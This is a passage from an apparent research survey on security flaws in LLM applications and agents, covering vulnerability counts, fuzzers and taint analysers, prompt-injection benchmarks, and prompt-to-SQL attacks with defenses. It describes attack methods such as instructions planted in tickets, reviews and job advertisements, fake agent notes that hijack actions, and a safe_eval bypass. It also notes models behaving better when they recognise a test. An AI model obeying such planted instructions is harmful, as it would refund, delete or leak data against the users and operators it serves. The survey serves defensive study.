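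Prompt injection accounts for 18% of one sample, while unvalidated output accounts for only 4.5% of another, and this difference is harder to explain. The advisories in the first sample are more recent, and some concern MCP servers, which barely existed when people reported most of the flaws in the second. The annotators may also have used the prompt-injection label when manipulating a model was one of several possible attack routes. The published counts don't show how much each factor contributed.

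Flaws that need a model tend to get high severity scores, partly because many of them allow code execution. In LiLCVE, 21 of the 41 such flaws (51.2%) are critical, compared with about a fifth of the entries in Shifat and colleagues' collection. The scores may also understate how difficult an attack is. OSV rates the PandasQueryEngine attack as low in complexity, although it works only if a model writes what the attacker wants.

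Ma and colleagues also tested how well AI could repair the flaws. They paired five coding tools with four models, from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A repair counted only if it blocked every variant of the attack and left the program's normal functions intact. On average, the 20 combinations repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws with a model in the path and about 37% of the other 75. The best combination repaired 22 of the 41, and newer models would probably do better.

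A LlamaIndex component ran SQL written by a model, which let an attacker create files through SQLite's ATTACH command. In one failed repair, a coding tool banned the word, which also blocked harmless queries containing a name like "attach". LlamaIndex's developers had instead configured SQLite to refuse the ATTACH operation.

It is less clear whether a model's involvement makes these flaws hard to repair. The developers' own repairs were larger, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14 for the other flaws. The odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times those for the other flaws, and controlling for programming language, severity, year or coding tool one at a time barely changed that ratio. With all the controls together, the ratio rose to 0.78, but Ma and colleagues give no confidence interval for that figure.

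### When running code is the purpose

Some of these components are designed to run code that a model writes, and maintainers and researchers disagree about whether that is a vulnerability.

LangChain's *Security policy* makes the developer responsible for containing the model. It recommends narrow permissions and sandboxes, and advises developers to assume that a model will use any access it has. For example, a model whose database credentials allow deletion may delete data. Under LangChain's rules for reporting flaws in its open-source projects, it is expected behavior for the framework to run a developer's code as designed. Prompt injection counts only when it is used to exploit a flaw in the framework's code. The rules also exclude deprecated features and applications whose developers have relaxed a secure default. LangChain has received 190 reports under this program and accepted 25,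 though the rest presumably include duplicates, spam and disputed cases.

LlamaIndex has taken a similar position. By 2024 its PandasQueryEngine was in a package marked experimental and ran the model's code through `safe_eval`, a function that permitted only certain libraries. HiddenLayer's *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024) describes a way around this restriction. Pandas, one of the permitted libraries, can load saved files from a web address, and some of these files run code when they load. An attacker can hide an instruction in a table that gets the model to write code loading such a file. LlamaIndex replied on the day it received the report that its policy exempts the experimental package from CVEs because the risk is known and the documentation warns about it.

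This is a reasonable answer for a component that openly runs arbitrary code, as the Python interpreter does. It is less convincing for a function named `safe_eval`, because a developer could fairly expect its list of permitted libraries to block harmful code.

Researchers also argue that an unsafe default is itself a flaw, because one repair to the framework would protect everyone who builds on it. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* makes this case against the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's official MCP libraries start a local server by running a command from a configuration, and several products let outsiders edit that configuration. OX Security, which sells a product that detects this pattern, asked Anthropic to restrict the commands. Anthropic declined, saying that the behavior was expected and that developers were responsible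 for the checks. The MCP project's security page states that this way of connecting to a server "is not a sandbox". According to CSO Online's *RCE by design*, the maintainers of LangChain's MCP adapters and of projects at AWS and NVIDIA also regard the behavior as intended or have declined to change it.

Anthropic has a point, because a program can't start a local server without running a command. Restricting which commands are allowed is also a weaker remedy than OX Security suggests. CSO Online describes two agent frameworks, Upsonic and Flowise, that had such restrictions, but both allowed a command that could be used to run any other. Still, a restriction in the official libraries would have stopped some attacks on products whose developers hadn't added their own checks.

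How these disputes end affects the totals. LlamaIndex's table engine got a CVE in 2023, and a way around `safe_eval` in LlamaIndex's core package has a 2024 CVE number in OSV's *llama-index-core Command Injection vulnerability* (2026). HiddenLayer published its finding about the experimental package without a CVE. A maintainer's exclusion doesn't always keep a flaw out of the records. In 2024 LangChain refused to pay bounties for flaws in its experimental package and promised to mark reports as "interesting or waste of time", but a flaw in that package has a score of 9.8 in OSV's *LangChain Experimental vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2026).

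For MCP, the number of vulnerabilities depends on whether one counts causes or products. OX Security lists ten affected products with nine different CVE numbers (one appears twice) and no CVE for the protocol. Someone who agrees with OX Security could count a single flaw in MCP, while someone who agrees with Anthropic would count only the products.

The research totals depend just as much on whether running model-written code counts as a flaw. If every such case were excluded as intended behavior, LiLCVE's 41 flaws would fall to 21, and the 24 output-validation flaws in Wang and colleagues' study would fall to 13. That is the extreme case, since some of these programs ran code where no developer intended them to.

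How a flaw is classified can depend on who seems to be at fault. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Llama-Index-Core package* lists a LlamaIndex component that could run code when it deserialized untrusted data. The entry is titled "Incomplete Documentation of Program Execution", which suggests that the main fault was a missing warning. A count of deserialization flaws based on such titles would omit it.

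### Gaps in the records

The public records depend on where people look for flaws, and people often look where they can earn rewards. Of the 529 flaws Wang and colleagues studied, 348 came from huntr, a platform that pays rewards for flaws in AI software. The 230 projects behind LiLCVE come from huntr's list of targets. Because the studies overlap, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

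A low count of vulnerabilities can also mean that nobody has looked for them. Before the "lc" flaw was known, Cyata found extensive earlier research on LangChain's tools and integrations but very few findings on its core library. A tally made at the time would have made the core library look safe, although it had contained the flaw for more than two years.

All these collections cover open-source software. A company that runs a closed agent as an online service can fix it without publishing anything, and open-source projects may also fix flaws without disclosing them. Ponte (2026), in *Infrastructure Compromise*, claims that LlamaIndex dismissed a report of code execution as "Not Applicable" and then fixed the flaw over two releases without a CVE. This is Ponte's own account, but if it is correct, scanners that rely on CVE numbers would not warn companies still using older versions.

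None of the counts measures how often attackers exploit these flaws. A flaw can have a severity score of 9.8 even if no one has ever exploited it. Wang and colleagues also scanned public servers for vulnerable versions, but a server running one has not necessarily been attacked.

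## Program analysis and fuzzing of LLM applications

Running the same search over every program in a sample can give researchers a more even picture than the public records do. Software testers have long used taint analysis and fuzzing for such searches, but both work badly when part of the program is a language model.

### Why a model hides the path

Taint analysis follows data through code from a source to a sink. The analyser marks data from the source as tainted, along with everything the program computes from it. It reports a possible flaw if tainted data reaches a sink without passing a check. In a program without a model, the whole path is in the code:

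```
city = request["city"]
query = "SELECT * FROM hotels WHERE city = '" + city + "'"
database.execute(query)
```

An analyser can find this flaw without running the program. An agent's code looks more like this:

```
reply = model(instructions + email)
call = parse(reply)
tools[call.name](call.arguments)
```

An analyser can't determine from the code which tool an email will reach, because the model picks the tool and its arguments at run time. It can assume that any email can reach any tool and report many paths that never occur in practice, or it can stop tracing at the model and miss the paths that do occur.

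AGENT AUDIT, a scanner built by Zhang and colleagues, cautiously treats all model output as tainted. It found 40 of the 42 flaws in a benchmark they had built, with six false alarms, while two general-purpose scanners found 10 and 11. Tracking model output explains only part of that lead, because 22 of the 42 flaws were exposed credentials or risky MCP settings. The scanner follows data only within single functions, so it can miss paths that cross between functions.

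Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for a harmful effect. A fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds, makes small changes to them and keeps the versions that look promising. A directed fuzzer favors inputs that bring execution closer to a chosen line of code. Random changes work well on a program that reads image files, because altering one bit can change which code runs. In an LLM application, altering one letter of "find hotels in Paris" produces a typo, and the model will probably search for hotels in Paris anyway, so the fuzzer has to change the meaning of the sentence to make the model call a different tool.

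### From call chains to generated prompts

The earliest of these studies left data out of its automated search. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, presented LLMSmith, which starts at functions that run code, such as Python's `eval()`. It searches backward for the functions that call them, until it reaches one that an application developer would use. The researchers then checked by hand whether an attacker could exploit each chain of calls. In 11 frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, the tool found 51 chains, of which 44 could run arbitrary code, a false-positive rate of 13.7%. They counted 20 flaws and received 13 CVE numbers. (Three of the 20 are LangChain functions that share one number.)

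They also attacked 51 public web applications that seemed likely to use the vulnerable functions. A model without an interpreter can make up a plausible result, so to check whether an application had run code, the researchers asked for things a model can't work out unaided, such as the cryptographic hash of a random string. Twenty applications passed this test, and 16 let the researchers run commands on the server. Another was open to SQL injection.

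The researchers had picked these applications for their likely exposure, so the 17 successes don't mean that a third of all LLM applications were vulnerable. However, 13 of the 34 failures were applications that didn't work properly, so those failures aren't evidence of safety. Access to the source code made a large difference: attacks succeeded on 14 of the 24 applications with public code and on three of the other 27.

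*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced LLMSmith's fixed set of attack prompts with a directed fuzzer, AgentFuzz, that writes its own. The paper gives the example of a flaw in an unnamed popular agent. One of the agent's tools searched documents with a permission check. If the tool's argument contained the marker "source_doc", the code split the argument at a colon and ran the text after it as Python. To exploit this, an attacker's prompt had to make the model choose this tool over two similar ones and produce an argument of the right form.

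AgentFuzz gives a model the names of the functions that lead to the sink and asks it to write a request that would make an agent use them. This works because developers give tools descriptive names to help the agent's model choose between them. The fuzzer then runs the request, records which functions the agent called, and scores the result. With the settings from the experiments, the score is

F = 0.5·S + 0.5/x − P

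where S is a model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the agent's actions match the target, x is the number of steps left to the sink, and P is a penalty for requests the fuzzer has already tried often. S can add up to five points, while the distance adds at most half a point when x is 1 or more. The search therefore relies far more on meaning than on distance, the usual guide for a directed fuzzer.

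If the agent calls the right tool but the argument fails a condition, AgentFuzz uses a constraint solver to work out what the argument must contain. It then finds the words in the prompt that the model copied into the argument and replaces them with the solver's result.

The researchers tested AgentFuzz on 20 open-source applications that run as web services and contain 828 calls to functions on the list of sinks. It found 34 flaws in 14 of the applications, and the researchers received 23 CVE numbers for them. All 34 were real, partly because the fuzzer reports a flaw only after its own test input has reached the sink. On the same applications, LLMSmith found 10 of the flaws and raised 332 false alarms. False alarms can occur because a chain of calls may exist even if no user can influence the data at its end, or if a check blocks every harmful value.

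AgentFuzz's misses are harder to count. Liu, Zhang and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 83 calls that it had not flagged and found one real flaw. They count this as a single miss, which gives a detection rate of 97% (34 of 35). But the sample covered only about a tenth of the unflagged calls. If flaws were equally common in the rest, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten, and its detection rate would be closer to 78%. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one case.

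*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses static analysis to track data from a model's output to sensitive operations. The paper calls this "prompt-to-anything" injection because the sensitive operation need not be one that runs code. The researchers searched 75 open-source repositories, and developers confirmed seven flaws and fixed five.

### Flaws that need several tools

The flaw that AgentFuzz missed was in Devika, an open-source coding agent. The agent stored the harmful text during one interaction, and the text reached the sink only during the next. A fuzzer that sends one prompt and monitors one tool will usually miss such flaws. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuzzer for flaws that depend on a sequence of tools.

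Suppose a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads one of the results, writes it to a file and runs the file. Each step makes sense for the task, and the search tool can't harm the computer by itself, but the four tools together let code from a stranger's web page run on the user's machine.

The tools in this sequence have both direct and indirect dependencies. The download tool depends directly on the search tool because it takes the address returned by the search as its argument. The dependency between the file tool and the execution tool is indirect because content passes between them through a saved file. Database records, caches and retrieval stores can also pass content between tools. An indirect dependency can outlast a conversation, as with the shop's old tickets.

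ChainFuzzer extracts possible chains by working backward:

1. It looks for tools whose code contains a sink and keeps those in which the tool's input can affect the sink. A tool that always runs the same fixed command doesn't count.
2. It links an earlier tool to a later one if the output of one fits an input of the other, or if one can save something that the other can read or run.
3. It asks a model to discard chains that no sensible task would require, such as summarising a document and then creating a database index.

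Wu and colleagues applied this to 20 open-source projects with 998 tools. They found sinks in 199 tools and extracted 2,388 candidate chains. They checked 200 of the chains by hand, and every link was correct in 183. The filter in the last step saves time, but it may remove some real attacks, since an attacker's instructions don't have to form a sensible task.

Next, ChainFuzzer tries to make the agent follow each chain. A model drafts a request that lists the steps, and the fuzzer runs the agent and records every tool call, argument, result and error. If the agent leaves the chain, a model compares the record with the planned steps and looks for the cause, such as a skipped tool or a step that needs a file no earlier step created. ChainFuzzer changes that part of the request and tries again. It accepts a request once the agent has completed the chain five times in a row. This succeeded for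 2,213 chains.

The fuzzer then adds a harmful test input where outside data enters the chain, in the user's message or in something a tool reads, such as a web page or database record. It reports a flaw if the input has a recognisable effect at the sink. For system commands, the input only has to influence the command the program is about to run.

The test found 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 projects. Of these, 63 required only one tool and 302 required several. The test took 68 hours and used 121 million tokens in total.

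| Type of sink | Harmful input from the user | Harmful input from data the agent reads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System commands | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| Program code | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| Requests to internal addresses | 44 | 53 | 97 |
| Database queries | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Templates that can run code | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| All | 225 | 140 | 365 |

In 225 cases the attacker is the agent's own user. This is serious if the agent runs on a company's server and the user is a stranger, but much less so if it runs on the user's laptop with no more rights than the user has.

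The other 140 cases resemble indirect prompt injection in that the harmful text comes from a page or a file, but ChainFuzzer supplies the request that leads the agent through the chain. A real victim would have to ask for something similar. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent completed the chain in 27% of runs with the first draft of the request and in 95% with the final version. Even the first drafts listed the steps, so an ordinary request would presumably complete the chain less often.

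The agents' model, GPT-5.1, also blocked many attacks. In 500 trials on flaws that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed, the original harmful input worked 18% of the time and altered versions worked 89%. The higher figure is a better guide to how often an attacker who can keep trying will succeed. Someone who plants a web page and gets one chance at a stranger's agent may have a success rate closer to 18%.

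The total of 365 also depends on how one counts, because only 199 tools contained a usable sink. Many of the findings must therefore end in the same tool, and one repair could remove several of them. Some of these tools exist to run code, as in the example of the patch, and their maintainers might consider the behavior intended. Wu and colleagues confirmed the flaws with their own automatic checks, and report neither CVE numbers nor confirmation from maintainers. Their study is good evidence that testing tools one at a time misses most of the dangerous paths in these projects, though it gives weaker support for the claim that there are 365 separate mistakes to fix.

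### Searching forty thousand MCP servers

A flaw in an MCP server can affect every agent that connects to it. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) searched 39,884 open-source MCP server repositories for command injection, access to files outside the permitted directory, and server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker can't reach.

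VIPER-MCP first runs taint analysis on an MCP server, where the path from a tool's argument to a sink is ordinary code. An alert may give only a file and line number, so another pass finds which of the server's tools contains that line. VIPER-MCP then writes prompts for an agent connected to the server and revises them until the agent picks that tool and the argument reaches the sink.

One of the flaws was in bytebot, an agent that operates a computer inside a container and offers 16 tools. Its tool for writing files inserted the file path, unchecked, into a system command that ran with administrator rights. An attacker could therefore take control of the container by including a second command in the path. The tool was described only as writing files, so a developer reading the description would have no reason to suspect that it could run commands.

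Sun and colleagues confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws by exploiting each one, and have received 67 CVE numbers. Their count excludes tools whose purpose is to run commands.

Fewer than three in a thousand of the nearly 40,000 repositories VIPER-MCP scanned were affected, even if every flaw was in a different repository, compared with 19 of ChainFuzzer's 20 projects. Much of this gap arises because ChainFuzzer's projects averaged about 50 tools each, while the larger collection includes simple servers with little to attack. VIPER-MCP also misses some flaws. In a comparison, it missed 7.7%, while two other tools missed 64% and 73%.

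### Harm that a list of sinks leaves out

All these searches start with a list of dangerous functions, so they can't find harm caused by functions missing from the list. LLMSmith's list had only three entries, which explains 16 of the 25 flaws that LLMSmith missed in the comparison with AgentFuzz.

A longer list of sensitive operations also flags more harmless code. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes three tools that all run a system command. The first passes on the agent's input, the second replaces it with a fixed value, and the third checks it against an allowlist. A search for the command function alone can't distinguish them. Despite the title, Cui's analyser still starts from a list of sensitive operations, but it also records where each operation's data comes from and whether a check protects the operation.

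Cui's analysis of 67 agent repositories found 23,866 sensitive operations and traced data from a recognised source to 41% of them. The share was 84% for file writes but 11% for external tool calls. Cui then reproduced 22 behaviors under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and 20 had protections or limits on their use that kept them from counting as vulnerabilities. Cui didn't choose the 22 at random, so they can't be used to estimate a general vulnerability rate, but they show that reaching a sensitive operation is not always enough for a working attack.

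Some harmful actions use no dangerous function. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, review eight classic web flaws that an attacker can reach through a model. Five have documented examples, and the other three are scenarios they constructed. In one documented case, a shop's chatbot looked up orders by number without checking whose they were. The numbers followed a simple pattern, so anyone could guess them and ask for other customers' email addresses and delivery details. An analyser that looks for text turning into code would find nothing wrong here, because the lookup ran as its developer had written it, with a valid number in a properly formed query.

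In one constructed scenario, a hostile web page makes the user's browser send a forged request that saves a false payment address in an assistant's permanent memory. No model reads anything at that moment. The damage comes later, when the user asks the assistant where to send money.

An attacker can also exhaust an agent's resources through many actions that are harmless in small numbers. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* presents a directed fuzzer for this problem that found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 popular agents.

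### What the findings have in common

| Tool | What the researchers searched | Flaws found | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 11 frameworks | 20 | Manual attacks; framework developers accepted 17 |
| AgentFuzz | 20 applications | 34 | Automatic and manual tests; 23 CVE numbers |
| TaintP2X | 75 repositories | 7 | Developers accepted all 7 |
| ChainFuzzer | 20 projects | 365 | Automatic tests |
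| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 MCP server repositories | 106 | Attacks through an agent; 67 CVE numbers |

A confirmed finding in these studies usually means that some prompt can make a real program perform a harmful operation in a test environment. But the tester generally controls the prompt and can revise it many times. AgentFuzz, for example, assumes the attacker is a user of the agent. The findings therefore apply more to services open to strangers than to a private assistant that receives one hostile email.

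The samples also overlap heavily. Thirteen of ChainFuzzer's 20 projects were already in AgentFuzz's sample, and six more were among LLMSmith's 11 frameworks, so only OpenClaw was new. Like the public vulnerability records, these samples leave out the closed agents that companies run as services.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a concert-ticket assistant that could fetch any web address, including those of an administrative service that outsiders couldn't reach. They tried four direct attacks on it, ten times each, with seven models. Llama 3.3 carried out all 40, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 carried out none. When they listed the permitted addresses in the prompt but left the tool itself unrestricted, every direct attack failed. They then hid an instruction in a customer's review, claiming that the list had changed. With Llama,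 this attack worked six times out of ten without the list and all ten times with it. The ten attempts took place within one conversation, so they weren't independent.

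## Experiments with injected instructions in tools and multi-agent systems

In an injection experiment, an honest user makes an ordinary request, and the attacker controls only some of the data that the agent reads while handling it. Researchers run many such trials and count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. This gives them the attack's success rate, which they can't determine from a diagram of the architecture.

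### One trial on the support assistant

Two benchmarks from 2024 established the method for these experiments. InjecAgent, by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues, tested agents with tools against a large set of attacks, but it didn't measure whether the agents still completed their tasks, as Shaw (2026) notes in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*. AgentDojo, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, measured this in simulated email, banking, travel and office environments, where one action can change what the agent finds later.

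A trial on the shop's assistant could use AgentDojo's design as follows:

1. The tester builds a small copy of the shop. It has an order for a kettle, an order that the attacker placed for a coffee machine, and an archive of old tickets.
2. The user task is the email about the cracked kettle. The agent completes it by refunding the kettle and answering the customer.
3. The attacker's goal is a refund for the coffee machine, which isn't broken. The tester adds an instruction to that effect to the old teapot ticket.
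4. The agent handles the email, searches the archive and receives the ticket as a tool result.
5. Code inspects the simulated shop to see which orders the agent refunded.

| | Kettle task completed | Kettle task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine refunded | The attack worked, and the customer has no reason to complain | The attack worked, but the customer will write again |
| Coffee machine not refunded | The agent resisted the attack | The agent resisted, or couldn't do the work at all |

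The attack success rate is the share of trials in the first row, and utility under attack is the share in the first column. Benign utility is measured in runs without the planted instruction. Without the utility scores, a model too weak to use the tools would look perfectly secure.

*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) examines successful attacks that leave no trace in the agent's final answer. These attacks depend on the agent returning to the user's task after it follows the injected instruction. The researchers could deliberately induce this return in four models on tasks based on AgentDojo. A business that relied on customers to report strange replies would miss these attacks.

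The check in step 5 has to be specific. If it tested only whether the agent used the refund tool, an agent that ignored the ticket and refunded the kettle would count as hijacked. Shaw found this error in an existing benchmark and rescored 258 recorded attack runs, which lowered the measured success rate from 21.7% to 1.2%. The benchmark's software had also failed to deliver 39 of its 43 planted instructions, because it inserted them only when a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases.

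Injected instructions had succeeded against one open model in 62.8% of trials on that benchmark. With both errors corrected, they succeeded in none of 43 trials, although the model read the planted text in 41 of them. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 8%, by the usual 95% interval.

### Success rates for models released in 2026

In Shaw's corrected tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra followed one of 43 injected instructions, or 2.3%, without any added defense. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found an average of 19.6% across a larger group of models when another model judged the runs, and 15.4% when fixed rules did. It warns that newer or more capable models aren't always more resistant. GPT-5 followed injected instructions in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. (The newer GPT-5.4 did improve on GPT-5, at 12.6%.)

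The most detailed figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which runs public competitions to attack AI agents. The benchmark contains about 1,800 of the attacks that worked on several models. These attacks try to make agents do things such as steal private data, destroy files or make payments, and they cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen.

A system card is the safety report that a developer releases with a model. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report results from nearly identical sets of attacks. The July figures below come from an older set of attacks and appear in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

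| Model | Attack set | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July | | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July | | 43.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September | | 9.2% |
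| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | | 27.0% |

Opus 5 and Sol both did worse in September than in July. By then, Anthropic had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its report. Much of the difference probably reflects the newer attacks, although some test conditions also changed. A low score on an old set of attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model handles newer ones.

The table is also a poor guide to small differences between companies. OpenAI reports Astra with its safeguards on. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, but with general filters that passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. (Attacks succeeded about equally rarely whichever model answered.)

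The success rate of attacks also depends on the kind of work the model does. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. VentureBeat found a similar gap in the February figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. The shop's assistant has only four tools, so it falls under tool use, the safest of these groups, but it no longer would if the shop let it use a web browser.

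### Why one attempt is not enough

An attacker who fails to get a refund on Monday can change the wording and write again on Tuesday. Each email costs almost nothing, and one success is enough. An operator who faces such people needs to know the chance that at least one of many attempts works. If a benchmark has m scenarios and a single attempt succeeds in scenario i with probability pᵢ, the average chance of a success within k independent attempts is

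Pₖ = (1/m) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Sol's attack success rate rose from 3.1% for one attempt to 20% for 15, but it would have reached 38% if every scenario were equally vulnerable. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* shows the same pattern over more attempts for an older model. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, whereas equal vulnerability would give 99% for a hundred. Some scenarios are compromised after a few attempts and others keep resisting, and an operator can't tell from the average which kind they are running.

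An attacker can instead send one email to many companies. If a thousand shops ran a model with a 3.1% attack success rate, and their assistants and the email resembled the benchmark's, the attacker could expect about 31 successes. The expected number is the same even if successes tend to occur together.

Anthropic points out that real attackers also have disadvantages, since they usually don't know how a company has set up its agent and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The benchmark's attacks are stronger than average because Gray Swan picked those that had already worked on several models.

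### How rates shift when the attacker adapts

*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuzzer that adapts its attacks to the model under test, which a fixed list of attacks can't do. The fuzzer starts with a collection of known attack texts and uses a small model to shorten, expand, rephrase or combine them. It prioritizes versions that succeed often or that work on tasks where all earlier attempts failed. The attacker must be able to run the same agent and learn whether each attempt worked.

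On AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini, the benchmark's handwritten attacks succeeded 38% of the time. AgentVigil's starting collection of attack texts reached 63%, and ten rounds of search raised this to 71%, so most of the gain came from the starting texts. The best texts were less consistent against other models. On the same tasks, they raised the success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 28% to 49%, left it at 22% for GPT-4o and lowered it from 12% to 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

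Adaptation can also change which model looks safest. Gray Swan trained an attack program called Shade on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. It then ran Shade unchanged on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. These are the results that Anthropic reports for models with extended reasoning on and no injection detectors:

| Model | Fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | Shade, share of attempts | Shade, scenarios broken |
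|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |

The first column covers all three kinds of work. For coding alone, Fable 5.1's rate was even lower, at 0.3%. A company that chose between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 based on the fixed attacks would pick the model that did worse against Shade. Shade is a harsher test than most operators will face, because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test.

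An attacker may also be able to choose where the injected text appears. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied the position and found that it mattered more than the wording style or the number of turns. Cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 67% of the successful injections. Claude Haiku resisted injections at every position, though partly because it made few tool calls. A benchmark that always puts the injected text in the same place would not measure such differences.

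### Simulated tools and familiar tests

The tools in these experiments are usually simulated. *NetInjectBench* (2026), for example, tests three small open models as assistants to network engineers, using tools that only record the actions each model requests. This makes the tests safe and repeatable, but they don't show whether a real network device would have accepted the command or whether an engineer would have noticed.

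Definitions of success vary too. In the ticketing application that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built, most attacks counted as successful only if the assistant both made the forbidden request and repeated the result to the user, so deleting an account without telling the user would have counted as a failed attack.

Models can also score better on a test because they were trained on something similar. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses it in internal evaluations. In those evaluations, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the improvement was about threefold. The two measures differ in other ways, including the number of attempts, but a model should be expected to do best against an attacker like the one it trained with. OpenAI has also retired two older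 injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores.

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. OpenAI lists this awareness among the limits of its alignment evaluations and cautions that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability elsewhere. Repeated attempts can reveal to a model that it is being tested. In Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's tests, Claude Opus 4.6's refusals shortened over a conversation from long explanations to almost single words. The later refusals are therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a stranger's first attempt.

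### Prompt-to-SQL attacks on LangChain

Most of these benchmarks test a model inside a program written for the benchmark. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) instead tested applications built on LangChain 0.0.189. The main one was a job site with a chatbot and a PostgreSQL database. The chatbot's database connection could read and change every table, so the model was the only safeguard.

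The experiments used two of LangChain's ready-made components, the SQL chain and the SQL agent. The chain fills a template with the user's question and the database's structure, and the model completes it with a query. LangChain runs the query, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again for an answer. The chain can run only one query per question, whereas the agent can run several.

Pedro and colleagues describe seven attacks, each of which they ran 30 times on GPT-3.5.

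| Attack | Rule in the prompt | Where the attacker writes | Chain | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | None | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Change a user's phone number | None | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Copy out the table of users | None | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table | Only read data | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data | Only return the user's own data | Chat | 100% | 100% |
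| Make the chatbot report that there are no jobs | Restricted | Job advertisement | 100% | 60% |
| Change a user's email address | Restricted | Job advertisement | Not possible | 100% |

In the first three attacks, the attacker asked directly in plain English or SQL, and LangChain's default template contained no instruction to refuse.

Rules in the prompt helped only a little. With a rule against changing data, the model refused a simple request to ignore its instructions and delete a table, but it complied when the attacker added a fake record of the chatbot having just carried out the same command. The attacker got around the privacy rule just by claiming to be the other user.

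In the last two attacks, the attacker posted a job advertisement and waited for someone else to ask about jobs. In the final attack, the advertisement's text imitated the agent's own working notes, so that the original question seemed to be finished and a new one begun. The agent changed the victim's email address, which would let the attacker take over the account. It then returned to the original question and listed the jobs without the hostile advertisement.

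This is one of the few direct comparisons between a chain and an agent. The chain could make only one query, which made the last attack impossible, but it was easier to fool with a false answer than the agent was. When the false answer didn't fool the agent, the agent either left out the false advertisement or listed it with the others.

The researchers then tried six more models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable to run the agent. Every attack except the last worked on the other four models. In the last attack, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but then mentioned it in the answer or kept repeating the update, and GPT-4 didn't carry out the attack. The paper's text once names a different attack for GPT-4, but the results table and the description fit this one. The researchers rewrote most of the prompts to suit each model, so the results show that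 the attacks were possible, but not how the models' success rates compare.

They proposed four defenses:

- **Database permissions.** The chatbot connects with an account that can only read, so the database rejects any attempt to change data.
- **Query rewriting.** Code replaces each sensitive table in the model's query with a version that contains only the current user's rows.
- **Preloading.** The application puts the user's own data in the prompt beforehand, so the chatbot has no need to look it up. This suits small amounts of data.
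- **A second model.** It reads each query result before the main model does and stops the program if it finds an apparent attack.

Suppose user 5 persuades the chatbot to ask for everyone's email address. Query rewriting turns the request into this:

```
SELECT email FROM (
    SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias
```

The database then returns one address, the user's own, whatever the model intended.

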